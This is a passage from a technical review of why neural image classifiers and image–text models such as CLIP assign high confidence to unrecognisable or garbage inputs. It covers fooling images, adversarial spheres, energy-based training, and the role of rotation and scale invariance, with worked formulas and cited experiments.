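On ImageNet, by contrast, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Retraining didn't help without this excess of fooling images. The new network had apparently learned to recognise the CPPN style, because it also put 45 of 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from the website into the fooling class. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the contrast with MNIST to the fact that CPPN images differ much more from photographs than from handwritten digits. Detecting a drawing style is useful against an attacker who keeps to it. But the test used only CPPN images, so the 11.7% is not evidence about static or images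 found by gradient ascent.

### Noise drawn at random, and a single step

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that evolutionary search was unnecessary for finding such images, except perhaps on ImageNet. Instead, they drew every pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%. Most of their networks used maxout units, which output the largest of several affine functions, so these networks were piecewise affine, like ReLU networks.

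| Classifier | Data | Errors on noise | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with separate sigmoids | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (no hidden layer) | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network with softmax | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

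The network in the second row has a separate sigmoid for each digit instead of a softmax, so its probabilities don't have to sum to one, and it can reject an image by giving all ten digits a low value. It still failed on two thirds of the noise. The softmax therefore makes the problem worse but doesn't create it. Depth doesn't create it either, since softmax regression has the same problem and no hidden layers.

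If valid MNIST pixels lie between 0 and 1, only about a third of the noise values behind these averages are valid, since half are negative and another 16% are too large. For CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, half that of the noise. They attribute the high confidence to piecewise linear models making more extreme predictions farther from the data, and this noise is far from the data. Hein and colleagues provide better evidence for valid images, because networks remained highly confident on their clipped noise, although on the colour datasets that noise was nearly white.

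The errors were also spread very unevenly across labels. On CIFAR-10, half were "frog", and none were "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck". Goodfellow and colleagues then added a single step along the gradient of the desired class. Success again meant a confidence of at least 50%. The step succeeded every time for "truck" but only 25% of the time for "airplane", the hardest class. The average over the ten classes was 75%.

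They also trained a maxout network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, without reducing its accuracy on digits. Taking one gradient step from a noise sample still produced errors. As in the retraining experiment on MNIST, the network improved on the garbage it was trained on, but a small search found new garbage that fooled it.

### Robust and energy-based classifiers

Later work changed the training objective instead of adding a class. Adversarial training shows the network inputs that someone has altered to raise its loss, with their correct labels. A joint energy-based model (JEM) gives the logits of an ordinary classifier a second use. It reads them as a joint density of image and label, from which the density of the image follows:

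$$p(x, k) \propto e^{f_k(x)}, \qquad p(x) \propto \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Dividing the first by the second gives back the softmax. If every logit rises by 5, the softmax probabilities don't change, but $p(x)$ becomes 148 times larger. Ordinary training doesn't constrain this overall level. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) describes an energy-based model as learning to give training images a high density and other inputs a low one. This is close to the classifier Nguyen and colleagues wished for in 2014, which would also estimate how plausible the image is. The user has to check both the softmax and the density, because the softmax can still be 99% for an image with a very low density.

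*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) reports that JEM training makes a classifier considerably more robust than standard training does, but that comparison concerns small-perturbation adversarial examples. The paper tests garbage inputs separately, under the name "distal adversarials", by starting from noise and searching for an image that the classifier labels "car" with more than 90% confidence. The classifier fails if the resulting image does not look like a car. High confidence alone is not a failure, because the valid pixel range contains pictures of cars, and a good search should reach 90% even on a perfect classifier.

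*Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* notes that the same kind of search on an adversarially trained classifier can produce realistic images. This is a real change from the static that people found in 2014, but it isn't a guarantee, because finding a realistic car doesn't rule out unrecognisable images with the same confidence elsewhere. Both methods change how a network learns but not what its units compute, so they can be used on a ReLU network. As long as that network is piecewise affine, its confidence still tends to 100% as the input is scaled beyond the valid range.

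### One image for many captions

Image–text models have no fixed list of classes. CLIP, the best-known of them, turns a picture $x$ and a caption $c$ into two vectors, $g(x)$ and $f(c)$, and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x, c) = \frac{g(x)^\top f(c)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(c)\rVert}$$

The highest possible score is 1, but in practice even a well-matched image and caption score only about 0.3. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, suspected that images other than photographs could therefore score higher than any photograph does. They searched for a single image that matches many captions by maximising its lowest score across them.

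The first targets were the titles of ten famous paintings. The paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 on their own titles, and a random noise image scored at most 0.18 on any title. An image optimised from noise over 1,000 gradient steps scored 0.54 or 0.55 on all ten. A second search, which did not use the model's weights, evolved the input of an image generator and reached scores from 0.32 to 0.38. A third search started from an existing picture and could change each pixel by up to 15 of 255 levels. It reached 0.45 to 0.49, but the picture remained recognisable, so the result is not a shapeless garbage image.

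In a test targeting 25 ImageNet classes, the unrecognisable gradient image scored higher than 99.9% of the validation photographs of those classes on the photographs' own labels. It also scored higher than 87% of the photographs from the 975 classes that the search had not targeted. Someone who uploads one such image to a picture database could make it the top result for many queries.

This failure differs from the one in AlexNet because a retrieval system picks the image that best fits a given caption, while a classifier picks the caption that best fits a given image. The fooling image wins the retrieval comparison. In classification, an image that scores almost the same on all ten titles would have its softmax probability spread over them, so the classifier's confidence in any single title would be low. An open list of captions can also include a label for noise, which ImageNet classifiers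 lack. The plain noise image scored 0.28 on the caption "Random noise image", as high as some paintings scored on their own titles.

The main CLIP models in these experiments are vision transformers, which normalise their activations and use smooth units, so they are not ReLU networks. The cosine also removes the length of the image vector. Unbounded logits therefore can't explain these results. Freiberger and colleagues found the same vulnerability in BLIP and SigLIP, two newer image–text models. A CLIP model with a residual network instead of a transformer was somewhat less vulnerable; its fooling images scored about as high as real photographs, but not higher.

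They tried two defences. The first shifted the image and text vectors towards each other, which cut the share of photographs that the gradient image outscored from 99.9% to 3.2%. Repeating the search on the shifted model raised the share to 63%. The second was a separate network trained to spot the visible traces of the search that starts from an existing picture. It was right 99% of the time on new images from the same procedure, similar to AlexNet's success with the CPPN style.

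### Unfamiliar inputs that nobody optimised

In ordinary use, a classifier is far less likely to receive an image produced by a search than a blurred, rotated or badly lit picture. Kang and colleagues saw predictions on such pictures drift towards the best constant prediction, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training set.

Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by training a second, simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. It scores 0.5 if it can't distinguish them and 1 if it always can. The new inputs included sketches of ImageNet objects, blurred faces, skin photographs from other countries and product reviews by other customers. Predictions were closer to the constant when the score was higher, both in convolutional networks and in a transformer for text. The evidence from the reviews is weaker than the rest, because the study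 used only reviews that the model had misclassified, and those probably had lower confidence to begin with. Most of the inputs also aren't garbage, because they still have a correct label. For example, a sketch of a dog still shows a dog, even if it is unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs.

Kang and colleagues attribute this drift to activations that shrink because they are poorly matched to the weights. Each layer's weight matrix responds strongly to a small number of directions, and activations from training pictures lie mostly along them. Activations from unfamiliar pictures lie partly in other directions, so multiplying them by the weights makes them smaller. This shrinkage accumulates across layers until the fixed offsets dominate. For example, if one of ten classes leads nine tied rivals by 8 logits on a familiar picture, its confidence is 99.7%. If the offsets alone would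 give equal logits, halving the last activations halves the lead and lowers the confidence to 86%. Reducing those activations to a quarter of their original size lowers it to 45%, and reducing them to zero lowers it to 10%.

Two observations support this account. When Kang and colleagues set the activations in a late layer to zero, the rest of the network returned a value close to the best constant prediction. They also trained networks to predict a mean and a variance, and the predicted variance rose on distorted pictures, which would be odd if unfamiliar inputs simply made every output smaller. The theoretical support is more limited. In an idealised two-class network, training drives each weight matrix towards a single direction, and inputs with little component along that direction produce almost no output. The theorem doesn't prove that unfamiliar inputs have this property, which is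 a hypothesis.

Kang and colleagues found two exceptions to this rule. When they altered MNIST digits along the gradient to make the network fail, the activations grew in every layer, and the predictions ended up farther from the constant than those for ordinary digits. The second exception involved no search. When they added impulse noise to images of faces, the predictions of an age-estimation network also moved away from the constant, possibly because the speckled texture resembled wrinkles. So a random corruption can also raise the activations if it resembles a feature that the network uses.

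Kang and colleagues then used the drift, which alone only makes a classifier less confident, to make a model abstain. Their model predicts a reward for each action, which is 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ on average, so once the model's predictions drift close enough to the constant, abstaining has the highest predicted reward. On four image datasets, the model abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar and earned more reward than an ordinary classifier. However, a search could presumably raise the predicted reward of a class just as it raises a probability.

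### Length and direction in the last layer

Pearce and colleagues reached a similar explanation from the last layer. If $z$ is the vector of final activations and $w_k$ the weight vector of class $k$, then, leaving out the offset, the logit is

$$f_k = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two. The length of $z$ works like an inverse temperature, so shorter activations give a flatter softmax. The angles matter as well. Pearce and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, the loss is lowest when the weight vectors have equal length and spread out evenly, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between any two. For three classes this means 120 degrees. The weights of trained networks came reasonably close to this arrangement.

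The table gives the confidence for three weight vectors of length 1 in a plane.

| Length of $z$ | Direction of $z$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | along one weight vector | above 99.999% |
| 2 | along one weight vector | 91% |
| 10 | halfway between two | 50% |
| 2 | halfway between two | 49% |

Unfamiliar pictures tend to produce shorter activations because they lack the features that the filters detect. The features they do contain rarely occur in the usual combinations. Both changes lower the confidence. To test the role of the angles, Pearce and colleagues fixed the last layer's weights in various arrangements and trained the rest of a small network on three digits. All the networks had a test accuracy of around 99.5%, but only those with evenly spread or freely trained weights were good at telling digits from pictures of clothing.

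Pearce and colleagues attribute the failures of softmax confidence on ordinary unfamiliar pictures more to overlap than to extrapolation. Overlap occurs when the earlier layers map an unfamiliar picture to final activations that training pictures also produce, so no function of those activations can separate the two. Networks pretrained on other data showed less overlap. These findings concern pictures that nobody optimised, whereas a search changes the picture to restore the length and direction of the final activations that a class requires.

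### Simple artificial test images

Photographs from another collection are a poor substitute for garbage inputs, partly because they often contain objects from the training classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random pictures from each of several collections used as out-of-distribution data for ImageNet. In three of the collections, more than half the pictures showed an ImageNet object. The evaluation then penalises a strong classifier for being confident when it correctly recognises, for example, the oranges behind a fruit bat. Their replacement dataset, NINCO, contains 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, which they checked one by one.

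The evaluation also included a set of synthetic images as "unit tests". These look nothing like photographs, and each type probes a particular weakness that might matter in practice, for example after a camera fault. Surprisingly many of the eleven detection methods struggled with these seemingly easy images, particularly methods that do well on natural photographs. A detector chosen for its score on photographs may therefore do worse than others on images from a broken camera.

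A network can fail a unit test at a confidence far below certainty. For both a residual network and a vision transformer, the threshold that lets 95% of valid ImageNet pictures pass was a confidence of only 38%, so an artificial image that gets 40% counts as a miss.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites a finding that recent models, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. But calibration is averaged over labelled images. Garbage has no correct label, so any confidence above the minimum is too high, and a test set without garbage can't reveal this overconfidence.

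### Why random draws miss what a search finds

A network can have low average confidence on random inputs and a maximum confidence near 100% over all valid inputs. The gap between the two grows with the number of pixels. Suppose ten classes are tied on a mid-grey picture with $n$ pixels, and adding $\eta$ to the picture changes the lead of one class over the other nine by $w^\top\eta$, where every entry of $w$ is $+m$ or $-m$. If each pixel changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the lead, the lead grows by $\epsilon m n$. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the lead typically changes by only $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$.

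For MNIST, $n$ is 784. With $m = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, which keeps every pixel valid, the coordinated change produces a lead of 9.8 and a confidence of 99.95%. A typical random change produces a lead or deficit of about 0.35, so confidence in that class stays below 14%. Choosing each pixel's direction at random would produce the best combination with a probability of $2^{-784}$, or about $10^{-236}$. Real networks are affine only over limited regions, but Goodfellow and colleagues' single step from "never a truck" to "always a truck" suggests that the calculation captures some of how they behave.

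Taking more random samples can't rule out confidently labelled images. If none of 10,000 random images gets a confident label, we can be 95% certain that fewer than about 0.03% of all such images do. That could still be about $10^{1884}$ of the $10^{1888}$ possible grey pictures of MNIST size. This bound also applies only to the kind of noise sampled. Average confidence has differed considerably between Gaussian noise beyond the pixel range, clipped noise, and moderate noise added to a real picture.

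A successful search proves that a confident garbage input exists, but it is little evidence of how often one would turn up by accident. A search can also fail because its method is too weak to find the inputs that exist. After 20,000 generations of mutating single pixels, Nguyen and colleagues had a median confidence of only 21.59% on AlexNet. That result alone might have suggested that large ImageNet networks were fairly safe, but gradient ascent reached 99.99% confidence on the same type of network.

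## A rotation-invariant network on two concentric spheres

Nobody can write down exactly which arrays of pixels are valid photographs, so Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset whose valid inputs are defined by a simple formula. Each valid input is a point in 500-dimensional space at a distance of 1 or 1.3 from the origin, and that distance determines its class. The valid inputs form two concentric spheres, and every other point is garbage. Gal and Smith use the spheres to argue that building rotation invariance into a network removes all its errors on valid inputs but can leave it confident about garbage.

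### Errors that 20 million random tests missed

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million different random points, using 50 at each of a million steps. They then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere, and it made no errors. The error rate on each sphere was therefore below 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence.

Next they searched for errors with what they call the manifold attack. It starts from a point on one sphere and takes a small step that increases the network's loss. The step usually changes the point's distance from the origin, so the attack rescales the point to its original distance. It repeats these two steps up to 1,000 times. The result always lies on the original sphere, so its correct label is known.

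The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These errors are small-perturbation adversarial examples, but they are as likely under the data distribution as any other point on the sphere. This refutes the idea that adversarial examples exist only where the data distribution has low density.

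The network also misclassified garbage inputs. Gilmer and colleagues plotted its predictions on two-dimensional slices of the input space. On a random slice, the boundary between the classes was close to the ideal circle midway between the spheres. On a slice that included a direction found by the attack, the boundary was badly warped, and the network confidently assigned some points with a length above 2 to the inner sphere. The far-field theorem applies to this network even though its hidden layers use batch normalisation. After training, batch normalisation rescales each unit by fixed constants, so the network remains piecewise affine.

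### How rare errors can be close to every point

Gilmer and colleagues proved that on a high-dimensional sphere, even a small set of errors must be close to most points. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that a model misclassifies and $n$ the number of dimensions. The average distance to the nearest error is then at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap around a pole. But in 500 dimensions, almost all of the sphere's surface lies near the equator, whichever pole one chooses, and a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost that far. The formula gives an average distance of 0.10 for this cap. On a circle, an arc with 1% of the circumference would leave an average distance of about 1.25. For an error rate of 3 in 10 million, the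 formula gives 0.22 in 500 dimensions, so the measured 0.18 does not point to an unusually bad network. Sixty further networks of three architectures also came close to the limit.

One of these architectures was a "quadratic network", whose hidden units square their input. Up to a positive factor, its logit for the outer sphere is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 - 1$$

where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The network makes no errors on the spheres exactly when every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. Training on 50 million points achieved this. Training on one million points left well over half of the coefficients outside the range, yet the network still made no errors on 20 million random points, because coefficients that were too large and too small cancelled out. Gilmer and colleagues also started one quadratic network with all its coefficients in the correct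 range. After 1,000 training steps it had adversarial examples again, although its average loss had fallen. So training can destroy a correct solution that the architecture permits but doesn't enforce.

Ordinary ReLU networks can have a more specific difficulty with this dataset. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, explain why a network can classify new random points correctly but misclassify every training point that one moves straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere. They study infinitely wide ReLU networks whose only offset is in the output layer. Scaling an input by $\alpha$ then changes the output to

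$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,c$$

where $c$ depends on the training data and the size of the offset. Suppose positive outputs mean "inner" and the network returns exactly 1 on inner training points and −1 on outer ones. Without an offset, $c$ is zero. An inner training point moved outwards then gets 1.3, and an outer one moved inwards gets −0.77, so both keep their old label. The network has learned which directions belong to which class, not how distance determines the class.

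Bachmann and colleagues' remedy is a larger output offset. In the formula, both moved points get the correct label once $c$ exceeds 4.3, and exactly the right output at $c = 7.67$. With that value, the output along the ray through an inner training point is $7.67 - 6.67\alpha$, which is correct on both spheres. But its magnitude still grows linearly far from the spheres. At ten times the inner radius the output is −59, which as a logit would mean near-certainty of "outer".

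### One training point per sphere

Gal and Smith point out that a network invariant to all rotations of the input space gives the same output for every point on a sphere. One training point per sphere therefore determines its output on all valid inputs, and if the network fits those two points, the manifold attack can't find any errors. This doesn't contradict the bound on distance, because such a network misclassifies either none of a sphere or all of it. But rotation invariance doesn't determine the network's output at other radii, where Gal and Smith expect that it may be wrongly confident.

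They compare this network with one that has no special invariance, and each with its idealised Bayesian counterpart. An idealised Bayesian network fits the training data perfectly and is, by definition, uncertain everywhere outside small balls around the training points. (For the invariant version, the training points include all their rotated copies.)

| Idealised model | Errors on the spheres | Coverage of the spheres | Garbage far away |
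|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | possible | not guaranteed, but high in practice | may get high confidence |
| Rotation-invariant network | none | full | may get high confidence |
| Bayesian network without the invariance | none | low | gets low confidence |
| Rotation-invariant Bayesian network | none | full | gets low confidence |

Without rotation invariance, a Bayesian network would avoid errors by rejecting nearly all inputs, including valid ones. Its balls can't be much wider than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres, or they would include points of the other class. Even the closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart, so a new valid point would almost never fall inside a ball. With the invariance, only the difference in radius matters, and that difference is zero for a valid input.

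The comparison supports using both properties together, but the last column follows largely from the definitions. Gal and Smith assume that Bayesian averaging produces enough uncertainty at all other radii, and rotation invariance does nothing to bring that about. (They reject an extra "don't know" class because its training set would have to cover infinitely many radii.)

They also write that their experiments show the garbage problem, but those experiments use versions of MNIST and photographs of cats and dogs, and none includes a network with built-in rotation invariance. Nobody else seems to have published such a test on the spheres. The quadratic network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on 50 million points probably comes closest. It had no errors on the spheres, and because all its coefficients were at least 0.59, its logit grows with the square of the distance from the center in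 every direction. This agrees with Gal and Smith's prediction, though it follows from the network's formula, not from a measurement of confidence.

Two other papers tested classifiers that ignore part of the input. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes a classifier that ignores one coordinate and reaches perfect accuracy on the spheres, because that coordinate contributes only about 1/500 of the squared length. Setting it to about 0.83 moves a typical inner point to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's output. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a classifier that uses the length of only some of the coordinates. An attacker can shrink those coordinates and enlarge the ignored ones, so that a point stays on the outer sphere but gets the label "inner". An invariance helps only if it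 matches the data, and here the true label stays the same when a point rotates but changes when one coordinate grows.

High coverage is also possible without built-in rotation invariance. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, connect all pairs of points closer than some threshold and compute a value for each point that changes little between connected points. This works on concentric spheres, where a nearest-neighbour classifier does badly. Two random points on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart, but an outer and an inner point are only 1.64 apart, so the nearest training point to an outer point is usually an inner one. Two inner points are about 1.41 apart, so a threshold between 1.41 and 1.64 connects most inner points to each other and few outer points to anything.

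### A classifier that depends only on length

A made-up classifier, which is not from any of these papers, puts numbers on the argument. Let its logit for "outer sphere" be

$$f(x) = w\,(\lVert x\rVert - 1.15), \qquad w = 46.05$$

and let a sigmoid turn this logit into a probability, which is the same as a softmax over the logits $f(x)$ and 0. The classifier is exactly rotation-invariant because it depends only on the input's length. Its boundary lies midway between the spheres.

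| Length of the input | Logit | Label | Probability of the other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −53.0 | inner | about $10^{-23}$ |
| 0.5 | −29.9 | inner | about $10^{-13}$ |
| 1 (valid) | −6.9 | inner | 0.1% |
| 1.15 | 0 | tie | 50% |
| 1.3 (valid) | 6.9 | outer | 0.1% |
| 2 | 39.1 | outer | about $10^{-17}$ |

Every valid input gets the correct label with 99.9% confidence, and moving an input along its sphere never causes an error. But the classifier is far more confident about an input of length 2, which belongs to neither class, than about any valid input. It is even more confident about the all-zero input, which is also garbage. Confidence falls below 90% only for lengths between about 1.10 and 1.20, so the garbage inputs that get high-confidence predictions include almost the whole interior of the inner sphere as well as points far outside the data.

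Further training would make this worse, because increasing $w$ lowers the loss on valid points. Doubling $w$ reduces that loss from about 0.001 to 0.000001, and reduces the probability of the other label at length 2 from $10^{-17}$ to $10^{-34}$.

### Why the pixels of a rotation-invariant classifier can't go straight into ReLU layers

The made-up classifier is not a ReLU network, because length is not a piecewise-affine function of the coordinates. A ReLU network that receives the raw coordinates can be invariant to all rotations only if its output is constant.

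Suppose such a network existed, with two or more inputs. Finitely many linear regions cover the input space, and on any region with an interior, the output is $\langle v, x\rangle + a$. Take a point inside such a region, away from the origin. The origin-centered sphere through this point has a small curved patch inside the region, and rotation invariance makes the output, and therefore $\langle v, x\rangle$, constant on that patch. If $v$ were not zero, the patch would lie in a hyperplane, which is impossible because the patch is curved. So $v = 0$, and the output is constant on each region with an interior. Because a ReLU network is continuous, the constants must agree wherever regions meet, so the output is the same everywhere.

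*A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (Pacini, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about individual layers. A layer is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way; invariance is the special case where the output stays the same. The paper shows that if every layer is equivariant to a connected group of transformations, such as all rotations, then activations applied to each unit separately, such as ReLU, permit only features that those transformations leave unchanged. A linear feature $\langle u, x\rangle$ of the raw input meets this condition only if $u$ is zero, because some rotation turns $x$ into $-x$ and reverses the feature's sign.

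Rotating a vector and then applying ReLU can give a different result from applying ReLU first. Rotating $(0, -1)$ by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, -0.71)$, which ReLU maps to $(0.71, 0)$. Applying ReLU first gives $(0, 0)$, which rotation leaves unchanged. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, show that the only invertible matrices that commute with ReLU are those that reorder the units and multiply them by positive factors. They also point out that a network can be equivariant as a whole without having equivariant layers, so the argument from linear regions is needed to rule out all ReLU networks on the raw input.

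A classifier can be exactly rotation-invariant and still use ReLU layers if it first computes the length $r = \lVert x\rVert$ and passes only this number to them. The far-field theorem then doesn't apply to the original input $x$, but it does apply to $r$, so confidence normally approaches 100% as $r$ grows.

Rotation invariance even makes the result more uniform. In a plain ReLU network, the winning class can depend on the direction in which the input moves away, and the theorem may not hold for a few directions. If the classifier uses only $r$, every direction leads to the same class with the same confidence. That confidence approaches certainty unless logits tie for the steepest slope, for example because all the slopes are zero, and training on two radii doesn't force such a tie.

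### Turning a picture is a much smaller symmetry

A rotation of the input space mixes all the coordinates of a picture. Some rotation of the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images turns a 4 into static of the same length. A classifier that is invariant to all such rotations could therefore use only the length of the pixel vector, which is a measure of overall brightness, and couldn't tell a 4 from an equally bright 7. Designers of image classifiers usually use "rotation invariance" to mean that the output stays the same when someone turns the picture on the page.

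A quarter-turn only moves pixels to new positions, so it is a permutation matrix $T$. One can make any classifier invariant to quarter-turns by averaging its logits over the four orientations:

$$F(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(f(x) + f(Tx) + f(T^2x) + f(T^3x)\big)$$

If $f$ is a ReLU network, each of the four terms is piecewise affine with finitely many regions, and so are their average and maximum. The far-field theorem therefore applies to $F$, with the condition on identical rows now referring to the matrices of $F$. The same holds for any finite number of angles. Turning a picture by 30 degrees requires interpolation between pixels, but ordinary interpolation with fixed weights is also linear.

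Averaging over the four orientations can lower confidence on a particular noise image. Suppose one of two classes leads by 8 logits in one orientation and by 0 in the other three. The average lead is 2, so the confidence falls from 99.97% to 88%. But if the lead of 8 grows in proportion to the pixel values and the others stay at 0, multiplying the pixel values by four raises the average lead to 8 and restores the original confidence. Because the network is exactly invariant, any garbage image it labels confidently also gets the same label with the same confidence in the other three orientations.

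Group-equivariant convolutional networks build the symmetry into every layer by applying each filter in several orientations. Rotating the image then moves the results between positions and channels. This works with ReLU because the rotation only reorders the units. Under Pacini and colleagues' theorem, such reorderings are possible for finite groups, but only invariant features are possible for the group of all rotations.

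Ordinary networks may learn a similar structure. Bökman and Kahl trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with horizontally flipped copies of the pictures, a common practice. The first-layer filters came close to being either symmetric or paired with a mirror image. They came closer when the training loss also penalized differences between the logits for a picture and its mirror image. So many image classifiers, including some that are confident on garbage, are probably already nearly invariant to flips.

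### What equivariant networks have shown about robustness

In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) tested networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found that rotation-equivariant networks were significantly less vulnerable than regular ones to attacks that use geometric transformations. This makes sense, since the architecture accounts for transformations similar to those the attacks exploit. But the result isn't evidence about how these networks handle static, because rotating static doesn't turn it into a valid picture.

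*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) tested convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against small pixel changes chosen to increase the loss. It added layers equivariant to quarter-turns, and in some networks also to changes of scale, but used no adversarial training. Networks that passed the image through ordinary and equivariant filters in parallel were more robust than the standard network. A ten-layer network with equivariant layers throughout kept 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an iterative attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.01.

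The results were less favourable on pictures with blur, noise, fog and other corruptions. The table gives the average accuracy over 19 corruptions at the smallest perturbation size, 0.01.

| Network | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|
| Standard | 7.3% |
| Parallel, with quarter-turns | 13.6% |
| Parallel, with quarter-turns and scale | 3.0% |
| Same three branches, with learned weights for combining them | 3.0% |
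| Quarter-turn layer followed by standard layers | 2.8% |

Only one of the four equivariant designs did better than the standard network, and at a perturbation of 0.04 every network's accuracy was below 1%. Adding scale equivariance made the parallel design more robust on clean images but less robust on corrupted ones, so more symmetry does not always help.

Wang and colleagues' theory also supports less than they claim. They prove that the gradient of the gap between two logits has the same size at a picture and at its rotated copies. All four orientations are therefore equally sensitive to small changes, but that sensitivity could be high. A second theorem compares changes along the set of transformed pictures with changes that leave it. For quarter-turns, this set consists of four isolated points, so there is no direction along it and the comparison is vacuous for the networks they tested.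 They did not measure confidence on garbage inputs, so their evidence concerns only small-perturbation adversarial examples.

### Invariance to scale

Unlike invariance to rotation, invariance to brightness prevents the far-field theorem from applying. A classifier that first divides each input by its length computes $f(x/\lVert x\rVert)$. Since $\alpha x$ and $x$ have the same direction for every positive $\alpha$, the output and confidence are constant along each ray from the origin. The all-zero input has no direction and needs a separate rule. The scale equivariance in Wang and colleagues' networks is different because it concerns the size of objects in a picture, not the size of the pixel values.

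With this invariance, no classifier could do better than guessing on the concentric spheres, because dividing by the length maps both spheres to the same sphere and erases the only information that distinguishes the classes. The invariance is more reasonable for photographs, because a slightly darker picture of a dog still shows a dog.

Normalisation removes the guaranteed rise in confidence towards 100% as an input gets brighter, but confidence can still be high. If the network assigns 99.9% confidence to static after normalisation, it does so at every brightness. A search can still look for directions with high confidence.

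Many current networks normalise their activations instead of the input. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations for the current input and divides by their standard deviation. If it follows a first layer $Wx + b$, scaling the input $x$ by a large $\alpha$ makes the offset $b$ negligible, and the normalised activations approach those of $Wx$ alone (provided the entries of $Wx$ aren't all equal). If the later layers are continuous, the confidence approaches a limit as $\alpha$ grows, which depends on the direction of $x$ and is normally below 100%.

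Placing the normalisation just before the last layer gives an explicit bound. With 768 features, and ignoring the learned rescaling that usually follows, the normalised vector $z$ always has a length of $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. The gap between two logits, without offsets, then satisfies

$$\langle w_k - w_r,\, z\rangle \;\leq\; \lVert w_k - w_r\rVert \cdot 27.7$$

If the two weight vectors differ by a vector of length 1, the gap can reach 27.7. With two classes, a gap that large leaves a probability of about $10^{-12}$ for the other class. The bound therefore keeps confidence below 100%, but is far too weak to prevent high-confidence predictions.

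Keeping the confidence below 90% requires a gap below 2.2, which would limit the difference between the weight vectors to a length of 0.08. But valid pictures also produce a normalised vector of length 27.7, so this limit would keep their confidence below 90% too, and coverage would fall to zero at Gal and Smith's suggested threshold.

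## Unrecognisable images that produce the same activations as a real one

Designers choose invariance to rotation or brightness on purpose, but a classifier also learns invariances that nobody chose, and some of these create garbage inputs. Suppose $h$ computes the activations of some layer from the input, and $g$ computes the logits from those activations, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$. If an unrecognisable image $x'$ produces the same activations as a photograph $x$, then

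$$h(x') = h(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x') = f(x)$$

Both images get the same label with the same confidence, whatever $x'$ looks like to a person.

ReLU units discard the size of every negative value, and layers with fewer outputs than inputs discard more information. A classifier needs to discard some information, since pictures of a dog from two angles should get the same label. But training doesn't ensure that the classifier ignores only what people would ignore.

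### A direction that leaves the logits unchanged

A simple example is a classifier for four-pixel pictures, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the top row and $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the bottom row. It computes two features, $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_3 + x_4$. Its logits are $5h_1$ for "light bar at the top" and $5h_2$ for "light bar at the bottom". The picture $(0.6, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1)$ has a light top row. Its features are 1.2 and 0.2 and its logits are 6 and 1, so the classifier predicts "light bar at the top" with 99.3% confidence.

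Adding $t$ to the first pixel and subtracting $t$ from the second moves the picture along the direction $(1, -1, 0, 0)$. This changes neither feature, so the confidence stays at 99.3% for any $t$. At $t = 0.4$ the picture is $(1.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$, which has one light corner and no bar, although every pixel is still valid. At $t = 100$ the top pixels are 100.6 and −99.4, which no camera could record. Doubling every pixel of the original picture, by contrast, would raise the confidence to 99.995%.

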